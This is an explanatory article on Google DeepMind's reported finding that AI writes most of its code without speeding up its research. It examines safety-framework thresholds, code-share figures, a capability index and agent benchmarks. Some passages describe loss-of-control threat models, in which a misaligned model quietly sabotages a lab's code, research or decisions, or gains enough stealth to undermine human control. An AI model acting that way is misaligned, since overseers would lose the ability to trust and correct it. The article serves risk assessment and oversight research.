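# Google DeepMind's October 2026 finding that AI writes most of its code without speeding up its research

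## What Google DeepMind reported, and why it looks for faster research

In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that AI was not yet making the lab's research noticeably faster, although AI was already writing over 75% of the lab's production code (code accepted into the systems a company runs). The finding appears in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the lab's new model, under the heading "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

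AI R&D is the research and engineering that goes into building and improving AI models. Google mostly calls it ML (machine learning) R&D. A researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, writes code to try it, runs the experiment on a cluster of chips, and interprets the results. Eventually the lab commits a great deal of computing power to a full training run. End-to-end acceleration means speeding up this whole process, so that more capable models arrive sooner. A lab can make one step much faster without speeding up the whole process by much.

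### The model and its safety report

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, announced the model of that name on 30 September as one for coding, office work and cyber defence. Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026) reported that its first outside users were a select group of trusted cyber defenders, who got access through the Fairwind Program. A second post by Kavukcuoglu, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), announced the model's general release on 13 October to developers, companies, scientists and consumers. The safety report came out with that release, as did Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), a post on the company's general approach.

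Much of the report covers harm that people might do with the model, through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The finding about research speed is in the part called "Loss of Control", which covers AI systems that people can no longer reliably direct or correct. It appears in Section 3.4.2, "Holistic Assessment of ML R&D Risks", which is about five pages long. The section gives a short threat model (an account of how harm could come about) and then two findings. One is that research has not sped up end to end. The other is headed "Some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

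These claims are about different things, the pace of the research and who does it, and either could be true without the other. A lab could hand most of its research to agents (AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal) and still release models at the old pace, perhaps with a smaller staff. Or it could automate one step that had been holding up everything else, keep nearly all its researchers, and move much faster.

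### Why faster research counts as a danger

Faster research is listed as a danger, even though laboratories want it, because of concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more with the next model.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab takes twelve months to release its next generation of models, and its safety staff need six months to test each generation and build safeguards for it. If each generation halves the time to the next, the gaps between releases would be twelve months, then six, three, and one and a half. The safety staff would have six months to spare in the first gap and none in the second. In the third, a new model would arrive before they had finished with the last one, even though they work as well as they did at the start. The halving is arbitrary, and the argument holds as long as building models speeds up more than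 checking them does.

AI will surely speed up the checking to some degree as well. But much of the checking is done by regulators, outside reviewers and a company's own committees, and it isn't obvious that a better model would make them faster.

Google DeepMind described its own version of this worry a year earlier, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). One of the report's four main threat models is AI progress so fast that it "challenges the response time of human oversight and governance". Another is proliferation, because AI that can do AI research makes it easier for malicious actors to develop dangerous capabilities. A third is a wide gap between those who have automated AI R&D and those who have not, which could destabilise relations between states or concentrate economic power.

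The remaining threat model is dependence on AI. A lab that relies on AI for its own research is exposed to misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A capable misaligned model could quietly corrupt the lab's work. Google DeepMind expects the harm to come through sabotage of code, research or decisions.

A lab can depend on AI even if its research doesn't accelerate. If AI writes most of the code at a lab that moves no faster than before, a misaligned model still helps build the next one. So the finding of no acceleration, even if entirely right, answers the worry about pace but leaves the worry about dependence roughly where it was. The second worry is smaller the more of the work people still do and check, which is the subject of the finding about automated components.

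Google DeepMind made the same separation when it set its thresholds. It traced the risks to two related capabilities, acceleration and automation, which would probably appear together but could each raise some of the risks alone. It did not try to calculate how much harm would follow from either, writing that the scenarios were too "abstract, uncertain, and novel". Instead, it used overall judgement to place the thresholds at the levels where it saw a real need for more protection. That seems fair given the lack of historical data, but it means that nobody can derive the thresholds from a stated level of risk or check them against one.

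### The thresholds

The thresholds are part of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and responding when a model has them. The company first published the framework in May 2024. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest on the company's *Frontier safety* page in late July. The Argon report follows that version's scheme, with Google DeepMind assessing the model against "tracked capability levels", a category that version 3.1 introduced.

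The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Two of them cover machine learning R&D. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if developers have already used it to speed up their work so much that AI progress is "substantially" faster than its "historical rates". It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it could take over everything done by any Google research team that works on making AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost.

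The two findings in the Argon report appear to show whether these definitions are met. The first is that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration, so the acceleration condition does not hold. The second is that humans remain involved, so the work is not fully automated.

The acceleration threshold is unusual because it describes something that has already happened. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities normally describe what a model can do, which a company can test before release. For this one, the lab has to look at its own record rather than test the model. Google DeepMind accepts this and defends the approach. For weapons or hacking, the company has to assume that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. For AI R&D, it does not expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than Google does, so it allows its own progress to count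 as evidence. This argument is reasonable about effort but weaker about skill, since a rival with the same model and budget might be better at organising research around AI.

A threshold of this kind also gives late warning. The framework therefore includes an "alert threshold", which Google sets slightly below the critical level to catch a model that might otherwise cross that level before the next full assessment. Google may use expert judgement and other information besides test scores for these alerts too.

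Google's definition also gives no number for "substantially" and no period for "historical rates". It compares progress with a trend that was already steep, so a capability index that keeps rising at a steady rate, as Google's has, counts as no acceleration however quickly the models improve. Google itself decides whether the definition is met. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post on the new version by a member of the research group GovAI, raises the general problem that the framework does not say when outside experts would take part or what they would see, and does not name anyone with the power to block a deployment. Anthropic has a threshold of its own, and METR, an outside evaluator, has examined the same question there in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

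### What crossing a threshold would require

Reaching either level would bring two sets of obligations, one about theft and one about use.

To decide how well a model should be protected from theft, Google uses a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommends level 3 for a model at the acceleration threshold and level 4 for one at the automation threshold. Level 3 may include measures that stop any one person acting alone from accessing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger protection of the data centres. Both are stricter than the "2+" that Google recommends for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is partly because most of the threat scenarios for AI R&D involve well-resourced actors, who could use the stolen model to build even stronger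 ones. The people a model would help most with a biological weapon, by contrast, have modest resources and are unlikely to carry out a sophisticated theft.

Google also argues against a higher security level at the acceleration threshold. It expects acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into how a company works, so someone who stole only the weights would get only part of the benefit. The levels are recommendations, and the company may accept a lower one if it judges its security adequate, for instance because its safeguards match what others apply to similar models. Google wants the whole field to adopt level 4.

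Before Google released a model that crossed the threshold, or put it to "high-risk" use inside the company, it would have to build safeguards, such as monitoring the model and limiting what it can access, and then assess the remaining risk. It would also have to write a safety case, an argument open to examination that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. An internal governance body would have to approve all this. The framework's glossary gives automating ML R&D as an example of high-risk internal use, so the approval requirement would cover the activity that raised the concern. It would not cover further development, so Google could keep training the next model while it wrote the safety case for this one. That is a notable gap if the fear is that models improve faster than people can check them. Google also says it aims to share information with governments if a model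 at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

Little of this was new in 2026. The previous version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), came out that September and has both thresholds in the same words, with the same security levels. But version 3.0 required approval for "large scale" internal deployment, while version 3.1 requires it for "high-risk" internal deployment, so a small team that lets a model run research on its own could now fall under the rule. Version 3.1 also merged machine learning R&D with misalignment, which had been a separate, exploratory section. It replaced two illustrative misalignment thresholds with one tracked capability level, for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control. Tracked levels are for significant harm, a step below severe. The merger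 probably explains why the Argon report puts a finding about the speed of research under loss of control. In the Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025, machine learning R&D was still a separate domain.

### One step and the whole process

The acceleration threshold concerns the speed of AI progress as a whole, but most of what a lab can easily measure concerns single steps of research. An imaginary ten-week project might involve two weeks of writing code and eight weeks of waiting for experiments, arguing over results and deciding what to try next. An agent that codes ten times as fast would cut the two weeks to one working day, and the project would take a little over eight weeks. The programmer could correctly report a tenfold speedup, while the lab would complete only about a fifth more projects a year. The effect on a real lab depends on how its time is divided between these steps, and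 on whether researchers use the hours they save to run more or better experiments.

Google DeepMind drew on several kinds of evidence, some of which measure research speed more directly than others. The code share, the fraction of new production code that AI writes, describes a single step of the research process. Tests of agents on Google RE-Bench, the company's internal set of realistic machine learning engineering tasks, also mostly describe a single step. A survey of leaders can cover the whole process, but it collects impressions, and people can feel much faster at their own work without the next model coming any sooner. The General Capability Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, comes closest to measuring what the process produces. But more computing power can also raise the index, so a jump would not by itself show that AI had sped up research.

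Google DeepMind used to rely more on the agent tests. When it cleared Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported a machine learning R&D result well below the alert threshold on RE-Bench, the public benchmark of research engineering tasks. A low score is strong evidence that agents aren't speeding up research, since they can hardly speed up work they can't do. But a high score is much weaker evidence of acceleration. As agents get better at these tasks, the tests become less able to rule acceleration out, and the lab has to measure the speed of its research directly.

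## How much of the code AI writes, and what that share counts

Google gives the figure of over 75% as a share of production code, so it probably doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of the programming behind Google's models. Much of the code in AI research never becomes production code. A researcher testing a new training method may write a few hundred lines, run the experiment, find that the method doesn't help, and throw the code away. AI could write a larger or smaller share of that code without changing the 75% figure.

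It is also uncertain whose code the figure covers. The safety report is about the lab's own research, so Google DeepMind probably counted its own code. But Google's chief executive had already given 75% for the whole company in April 2026, and the lab may have reused that number. A company-wide share would include the code for Search, Android, YouTube and Google's other products, most of which has little to do with making better models. It would still be some guide to the lab's share, because the lab's engineers presumably use similar tools. But an average would not show whether AI wrote, for example, 90% of the code for a shopping page and only 40% of the code for a training run.

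### From a quarter to three quarters

Google's public figures go back at least to the third quarter of 2024, when Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said AI was generating more than 25% of the company's new code. Jung (2026), in *Half of Google's Code Is Now AI-Generated*, a post for the security company Apiiro, put the share at roughly 50% by the last quarter of 2025. On 22 April 2026 Pichai put it at 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The share therefore rose from a quarter to a half in about a year, then reached three quarters about half a year later.

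That is fast adoption, but AI's share can rise whether or not the total amount of code does. Suppose a company accepted 100,000 lines of new code a month in 2024, of which people wrote 75,000, and AI now writes 75% of the total. If people still write 75,000 lines a month, the total has tripled to 300,000. If the total is still 100,000, people now write only 25,000. The first case at least leaves room for faster research, although three times as much code needn't be three times as useful.

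The wording also differs, since Pichai spoke of "new code" and the Argon figure is for production code. The two terms probably mean much the same thing here, because the April figure was for code subject to engineers' approval, and approved code normally goes into production. The Argon figure is very unlikely to be a share of all the code Google runs. AI was writing only about a quarter of new code in 2024, and presumably less before that, so unless Google has since replaced nearly all its code, AI's share of the total must be well below its share of new code.

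If both figures do describe new code across the company, it is hard to tell how much changed between April and October, because "over 75%" could mean 76% or 85%. That difference matters, since at 85% people write 15 lines in every hundred, over a third fewer than the 24 they write at 76%.

### Characters, lines or changes

A percentage of code also needs a unit, and neither "new code" nor "production code" specifies one. Suppose a programmer types the first 20 characters of a line and accepts an autocomplete tool's suggestion for the remaining 60. AI wrote 75% of the characters. If the unit is lines, AI wrote all or none of it, depending on the rule for mixed lines. If the unit is pull requests (proposed sets of code changes submitted for review), the whole request might count as AI-written because the tool contributed to it, or as human-written because a person submitted it.

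What the share means depends heavily on whether completions like this count as AI-written. Code that a person approves can still count, since Pichai's April figure was for code that AI had generated and engineers had to approve. A completion that a programmer accepts fits that description, and so does a thousand-line program that an agent writes from a one-sentence request. In 2024 most AI-generated code at any large company was probably completions, because agents were still weak. By 2026 agents wrote much more of it. So the rise from 25% to 75% may understate how much the work changed, because it counts completions and agent-written programs alike.

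Counting lines also gives each one the same weight. A twenty-line change to how a model learns can matter more to AI progress than ten thousand lines of tests. Some good engineering removes code, which a share of new code doesn't count.

These problems make it hard to compare Google with anyone else. EconoTimes compared the company's figure with a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. The survey's 1,149 respondents, all technology professionals who wrote code or managed developers, estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That is lower than Google's 50% from autumn 2025, even though it includes code that AI only assisted with. Google may have been ahead, but people estimating their own work may also count differently from a company that measures it. Nobody has measured the share for the industry as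 a whole.

### Changes that nobody steered

Google's second measure, the share of pull requests made by autonomous agents, is a closer indicator of whether AI is replacing human work. That share rose from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September. If it kept growing at the same proportional rate, agents would be making half of all pull requests around the end of 2027. If it kept gaining the same number of percentage points each month, they would reach half in 2030. Two data points aren't enough to tell which projection is right, or whether either is, but the gap between the dates is a reason to be careful with claims that full automation of coding is either imminent or distant.

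The news site Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is almost certainly the share of all changes in which a person had some part, calculated by subtracting the 11.9% from 100%, and not the share of agent-written changes that needed human help. Decrypt's figure is for code changes in general, and a separate measurement of the agents' work would be unlikely to produce the same number. The 88% therefore adds no evidence beyond the 11.9%.

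The 88% covers very different amounts of human work. It includes people who write every line by hand and people who type one sentence and let an agent do the rest. If Google's engineers moved from the first way of working to the second over the next year, their work would change enormously, but the 88% would stay the same. The figure also doesn't show that all of this human involvement was necessary. Some of it may come from company policy or from engineers' habit of checking on the work.

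The 11.9% is the share of pull requests that agents made without help, but a person may still have chosen the task, or set up the system that chose it, and may have to approve the change. If the count includes proposals that reviewers later rejected, the agents' share of accepted changes could be lower than 11.9%. A pull request that corrects a typing error also counts as much as one that redesigns a training system. Companies will naturally give agents small, well-defined jobs first, so the agents' share of pull requests could be larger than their share of the effort.

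### How both figures can be true

AI writes three quarters of the code, yet people take part in seven out of eight changes. Both can be true because AI also writes code in the changes people take part in. For example, a hypothetical team makes 80 changes of 100 lines each in a week, or 8,000 lines. Agents make 10 of the changes, or one in eight, without human help, and write all 1,000 lines in them. People take part in the other 70 changes, where they type 2,000 lines and AI writes 5,000. AI has then written 6,000 of the 8,000 lines, or 75%.

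Now suppose the team stops typing code entirely but still tells the AI what to write in those 70 changes and corrects it when it goes wrong. AI's share of the code rises to 100%, but the share of changes it makes without a human stays at one in eight, so the team still needs all of its people.

The share of changes made without a person can also rise while the code share stays the same. Suppose that agents learn to make 40 of the 80 changes alone, while people keep typing 2,000 lines in the remaining 40. AI still writes 6,000 of the 8,000 lines, or 75%, but half of the changes now happen without a person, compared with one in eight before. Someone who tracked only the code share would miss what might be a major change in how the team works.

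The share of autonomous pull requests is therefore a better measure of automation than the 75% figure, which is compatible with almost any level of human involvement. Google DeepMind's automation threshold would be met if AI could do all the work of a team of researchers, and a model that needs a person to steer it through most changes clearly can't. But even if agents made every pull request, Google could still be short of the threshold, because a research team does much more than change code.

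### What adoption can show about speed

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats writing code mostly as part of designing experiments, which is only one stage of AI R&D. AI can also help with the other stages in ways that the share of code it writes doesn't measure. The paper cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A lab that used AI to drop bad ideas sooner might save months of work without having AI write any more code.

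So the code share misses some of the help that AI gives and counts some code that makes no difference to the pace of research. To estimate AI's effect on research speed from that share, one would need to know how long people would have taken to write the same code and how much the rest of the process gains from faster coding. In evidence from outside Google, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found that gains in coding productivity across 718 firms did not fully pass through to software output.

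Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for automation and its effects, and none of those meant to measure the extent of automation is a share of code. One metric is how researchers divide their time. If engineers now spend their mornings reviewing what agents wrote overnight, a record of their hours would show it, while AI's share of the code would only rise. Another is a randomised trial that compares people with AI, which gets round the problem of not knowing how long the work would otherwise have taken. They also suggest tracking the number of researchers and the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computer chips, rather than labour. But a lab's capital share could rise because AI had taken over researchers' jobs, or just because the lab had bought a bigger cluster for its next training run. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric is enough, and want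 companies to use several together so that each can make up for the others' weaknesses.

Adoption figures are still useful. A low share of AI-written code would be strong evidence against acceleration, as a low score on the agent tests would be, and a high share removes that objection. A high share also shows that engineers find the output good enough to accept. Benchmark scores can't establish this, because a model may do well on a test and badly in a large, untidy codebase.

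Adoption figures are more relevant to dependence and oversight than to speed. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. More AI-written code could widen this gap, because agents produce more work for people to check and people who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs, a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not tolerate, and researchers with less routine work could spend more time checking.

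The 75% and 11.9% figures are not enough to determine which effect is larger. That also depends on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI, and on whether AI helps safety teams as much as it helps everyone else, both of which Chan and colleagues say are unclear. A company could investigate the first by rechecking approved changes and counting the errors its reviewers missed, though Chan and colleagues rate such retrospective studies among the most laborious of their proposals. If AI wrote three quarters of the code for both safety researchers and everyone else but saved the safety researchers much less time, safety work would fall behind, and the code share would not show it.

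## How research speed was measured

Google DeepMind's most direct evidence on research speed comes from its General Capability Index (GCI). If AI were making the lab's research much faster, better models should arrive sooner and their scores should rise faster. Instead, scores rose at a steady rate for about two years, apart from a jump with Gemini 4 Argon that Google attributes to other causes. Whether this rules out acceleration depends mostly on how large a speed-up would have to be to change the trend noticeably, and on what else changed in those two years.

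### From benchmark scores to one number

The GCI draws on the scores of 123 models on 92 benchmarks. Benchmarks go out of date, and every model may fail one in 2023 that every model passes in 2026. A strong model tested mostly on hard benchmarks could also average less than a weak model tested on easy ones, so averaging each model's scores would not work.

Google does not appear to have published how it fits the GCI. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind a similar index, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employed two of its five authors, so the GCI may well work in much the same way, though Google's formula could differ.

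In Epoch's method every model has an ability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between ability and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a model with an ability of 1 should score 12%, and models with abilities of 2, 3 and 4 should score 50%, 88% and 98%. Raising ability from 2 to 3 adds 38 percentage points, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 10, so a benchmark separates models well only when their abilities are near its difficulty.

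Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a program estimates them. It starts with rough guesses and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This works even if most models have taken only a few of the benchmarks. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, the program can compare A with C. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The abilities of the best models turned out to rise in a roughly straight line over time. The method didn't force that result, because the program wasn't given release dates.

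The units are arbitrary. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predicted scores, and so does adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public version of the index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the GCI has a scale of this kind, a score of 2.9 doesn't mean that a model is 5.8 times as capable as one that scores 0.5. One also can't compare Google's pace with the 0.55 points a year that Ho and colleagues found for the industry's best models, but one can compare how fast a single index rose in two periods.

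Even that comparison assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Epoch AI says this should hold in theory, but Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because so few models have done well on them. The scale is therefore least certain at the top, where an acceleration would first appear.

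### The trend, and Argon's place above it

Google's series runs from about 0.5 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024 to 2.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, an average gain of roughly 0.1 points a month. Argon, which Google made generally available in October, scored 3.3. If 3.8 Flash was on the trend line, the line would have reached about 3.0 in October, which puts Argon 0.3 points, or about three months, ahead. Scores are given to one decimal place, so rounding alone could change that lead by a month.

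Google attributed the above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt. It did not credit AI with doing the research.

Outside measures broadly support the finding that the pace of research held steady, at least up to February 2026. On its own index, Epoch AI scores Google's flagship models at 145 for June 2025 in *Gemini 2.5 Pro (Jun 2025)*, 153 for that November in *Gemini 3 Pro* and 156 for the following February in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. That is a gain of about 1.3 points a month, close to the pace of the best models in the industry.

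The same three scores are only weak evidence of a slowdown. Google's models gained about 1.5 points a month up to November and 1 point a month after it, a drop of a third, but scores like these are uncertain by several points. A data table from Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, a score of 149, with what appears to be a range from 146 to 155. Those nine points equal about seven months of progress at Google's pace. A flagship model tested on more benchmarks probably has a narrower range, but a change of half a point a month over one winter could easily be noise.

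Argon's jump looks real and is unlikely to be the result of Google choosing flattering benchmarks, because it also appears on the testing company Artificial Analysis's own index. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company gave the model 53 points, 12 more than Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Google's best score had therefore risen by 11 points between February and early September, and then rose by another 12 within about a month. This puts Argon about six months ahead of the earlier pace, compared with Google's estimate of three. The six-month estimate is no better than Google's, because it extrapolates from only two models and a point may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the index.

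### What a steady line can hide

The lab's compute and staff both grew over these two years, so the line shows the combined effect of everything Google put in, including AI's help.

The part due to compute is easier to estimate. Ho and colleagues model ability as k × ln(compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Each doubling of compute therefore adds the same number of points, and a lab that multiplies its compute by the same factor every year improves at a constant rate from compute alone. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, in each of which Meta used the same training recipe at several sizes. Doubling compute then adds about 0.12 points. The industry gained 0.55 points a year, with about 0.30 from better algorithms and the remaining 0.25 from compute, which corresponds to compute growing about four and a half times a year. The split is very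 uncertain, since their range for algorithms alone runs from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year.

Figures from a later Google DeepMind paper give a similar split between hardware and algorithms. According to 快科技's *AI成本或暴降百万倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, the compute that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on AI hardware 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. The first two together increase compute 3.75 times a year, so algorithms account for about 45% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. On either estimate, roughly half of the progress comes from buying more and better chips, which would continue for a while even if the lab's research stopped improving.

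Slower growth in compute could therefore hide a speed-up in research. If the growth of training compute fell from 4.5 times a year to 2 times, compute would add only 0.12 points a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues. The line would still stay straight if algorithms improved almost 50% faster. There is no sign that this happened at Google, which was spending heavily on data centres. But total spending is a poor measure of training compute, because Google also needs a great deal of compute to serve its users and doesn't publish the split.

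The lab also had problems that may have slowed its research. Fortune (2026) reported in June that two of its best-known researchers were leaving, Noam Shazeer and the Nobel laureate John Jumper. A month later, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) cited half a dozen current and former employees who said that poor morale was contributing to late releases. If problems like these made research 15% slower while AI made it 18% faster, the two effects would almost exactly cancel. This is speculation, and nobody outside the lab can say whether the departures mattered much. Such an offset would not affect the acceleration threshold, which depends on the actual pace of progress, but it would matter a lot to anyone forecasting what happens once the problems pass.

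Google's choice of starting point matters too. Ho and colleagues found that the industry's rate of progress rose in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. Google's series begins after that, so its "historical" rate is probably the faster of the two. The cause of the increase is not clear. Ho and colleagues connect it with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but it began several months before the first of these. AI was writing only about a quarter of Google's new code later that year, so automated research is unlikely to be the cause, and it seems that progress can nearly double without it.

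### How large a speed-up would show

At the usual rate of 0.1 points a month, the GCI rises 0.6 points in six months. If progress were 20% faster, it would rise 0.72 points. The extra 0.12 is less than half of Argon's departure from the trend, and Google could not reliably distinguish it from normal variation between models. If the rate of progress doubled, the extra would be 0.6 points, which is twice Argon's departure and would be easy to notice. The table gives the extra points for other cases.

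| Speed-up in overall progress | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 100% (doubling) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Argon's 0.3 points match two of these cases, a 50% speed-up that had lasted six months and a doubling that had lasted three months. The newest score is therefore about what a large recent acceleration would produce, so the finding of no acceleration depends on Google's explanation of that score as well as on the straight line formed by the earlier scores.

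The figures in the table also apply only if everything gets faster, including the growth of compute. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, and algorithms account for about half of all progress, the effects are about half as large. In six months, a 20% speed-up would then add about 0.06 points, and even a doubling would add only about 0.3, no more than Google has already attributed to compute and organisation.

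The choice of benchmarks adds another error of similar size. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly removed benchmarks at random and refitted their index, the industry's slope was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 points a year, or about 20% either side of the midpoint. Some of this error would cancel out if Google compared earlier and later models on the same benchmarks. But old benchmarks become too easy for later models, so Google has to keep adding new ones.

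Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect an acceleration. They simulated benchmark scores for models whose true abilities began to improve at two, four or eight times the earlier rate, and measured how long the method took to detect the change. With realistic noise, it detected a doubling within two or three months if every model sped up. But when the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and they recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation. They did not test an acceleration as small as 20%, and their simulations had dozens of new models a year, many more than one lab is likely to release. Still, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found roughly a doubling on Anthropic's version of the index, so a large change at a single lab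 is apparently detectable.

Recent changes in research speed are harder to detect because the index gets a new point only when there is a new model to score, and the research behind a model comes months earlier. A researcher has to find an improvement and test it at small scale before the lab commits to a long training run, which is followed by further training and safety tests. If these steps take nine months, and AI had doubled research speed in July 2026, the first models to benefit fully would appear in spring 2027. Agents' share of Google's pull requests rose by more than half between April and September, probably too late to affect most of the work behind Argon. The delay is shorter for improvements to the last stages of training, which can reach users within weeks.

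Release decisions move the points as well. A model that comes out three months late looks three months less impressive against the trend, and Argon would have been almost exactly on the line if Google had held it until January. Google had expected to release another flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but still hadn't done so by early September, when Fortune (2026) reported on the delay. Meanwhile, it had released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, and it cited that pace as a sign that it was at the forefront of recursive self-improvement. Frequent releases are weak evidence for this, because a lab that improves at a constant 0.1 points a month can release one model a year that gains 1.2 points, or twelve that gain 0.1 each.

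### Whether compute explains Argon's score

The scale used by Ho and colleagues allows an estimate of how much extra compute Google's explanation would need. Three months of normal progress is about 0.14 points on that scale. With k at 0.168, a model needs about 2.3 times as much training compute to gain that much without better algorithms. Their estimates of k for the separate Llama families put the multiple between two and three. This assumes that Google's models respond to compute as Meta's did, and that Google's index relates to compute as Epoch's does, but the estimate would have to be far off to make the explanation implausible.

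A factor of 2.3 is small for a new flagship. Artificial Analysis pointed out that Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months. Flash models are built to be cheap and fast, so a flagship very likely took several times more compute than the previous month's Flash model.

But the difference in size also complicates the trend, because Google's line starts with a Pro model and ends with a Flash model. If 3.8 Flash used less compute than a flagship of the same date would have, Google needed better algorithms to keep it on the line, and the steady slope understates how fast the algorithms were improving. Argon would then be the first large model to show the full effect of that improvement. Extra size evidently wasn't enough by itself. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune, Google discarded several candidates for its delayed flagship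 because they did not improve enough on Flash. Something besides size probably changed between those candidates and Argon. It could have been more staff, a better-run project or researchers who got more done with AI, all of which fit Google's phrase "organisational investment".

Outsiders can't settle this at present because they don't know how much compute went into Argon and the models that define the trend, and Google doesn't usually publish such figures. Google could provide better evidence than a single compute total by training a few smaller models with Argon's recipe and scoring them on the GCI. The slope between them would show how many points extra compute adds, as the Llama families did for Ho and colleagues. The rest of the 0.3 points would have to come from better algorithms and data. That still wouldn't show whether people or AI had found the improvements, but it would put an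 upper limit on AI's contribution.

Google's argument is strongest against a large acceleration that began some time ago. AI's share of the company's new code rose from a quarter to three quarters over almost the same period as the GCI series. If AI-written code greatly sped up research, the slope should have risen during that time, but it did not before Argon. Compute and staff were also growing, so a large gain from AI could have stayed hidden only if something offset all three. For Argon itself, a moderate amount of extra compute is a simpler explanation than a sudden change in how research works. If the rate of progress had doubled in late 2025, the line would now be about a point higher, far above even Argon. A 20% speed-up over the same period would add only about 0.2 points, which could go unnoticed, and faster coding alone might not achieve more than that.

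The next flagship should help distinguish between the explanations. If Google releases one in April 2027 with an ordinary amount of compute, and nothing else has changed, it should score about 3.6, back on the old line. If the extra compute behind Argon was a lasting step up, the new model should score about 3.9, still three months ahead of that line. If Argon was the beginning of a doubling in the rate of progress, the score should be closer to 4.5.

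## Which research tasks AI agents can finish alone

Google DeepMind's most direct evidence on what agents can do without help comes from Google RE-Bench, a set of 74 machine learning engineering tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed about half of its runs, compared with 27% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of that gap comes from progress over time, and some probably comes from comparing a flagship model with a smaller one.

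Half is far below the automation threshold. It also doesn't mean that agents could take over half of a research team's work, because that depends on what the tasks are like, which ones the agents fail, and whether anybody notices the failures.

### What a task looks like

The best public guide to such tasks is METR's original RE-Bench from 2024, which Google's suite appears to be named after. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents seven open-ended research engineering problems, with data from 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts. In each problem, the person or agent gets a starting solution, a machine with one to six powerful graphics chips, and a way to score their progress. One problem provides a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data), and the task is to make the script run faster without changing what it does. An agent might time each part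 of the script, rewrite the slowest part, rerun the script, and keep the change if it ran faster.

The natural score for such a problem is a number, like the running time, so someone has to choose a pass mark to count successes. An agent that makes the script 20% faster succeeds if the mark is 10% and fails if it is 50%. Google's figure counts completed runs, so it must depend on some rule of this kind, and a stricter rule would lower Argon's score even if the model stayed the same.

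When METR first ran its benchmark, Wijk and colleagues found that AI agents were quick to find a first improvement, but human experts gained more from extra time. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and they scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

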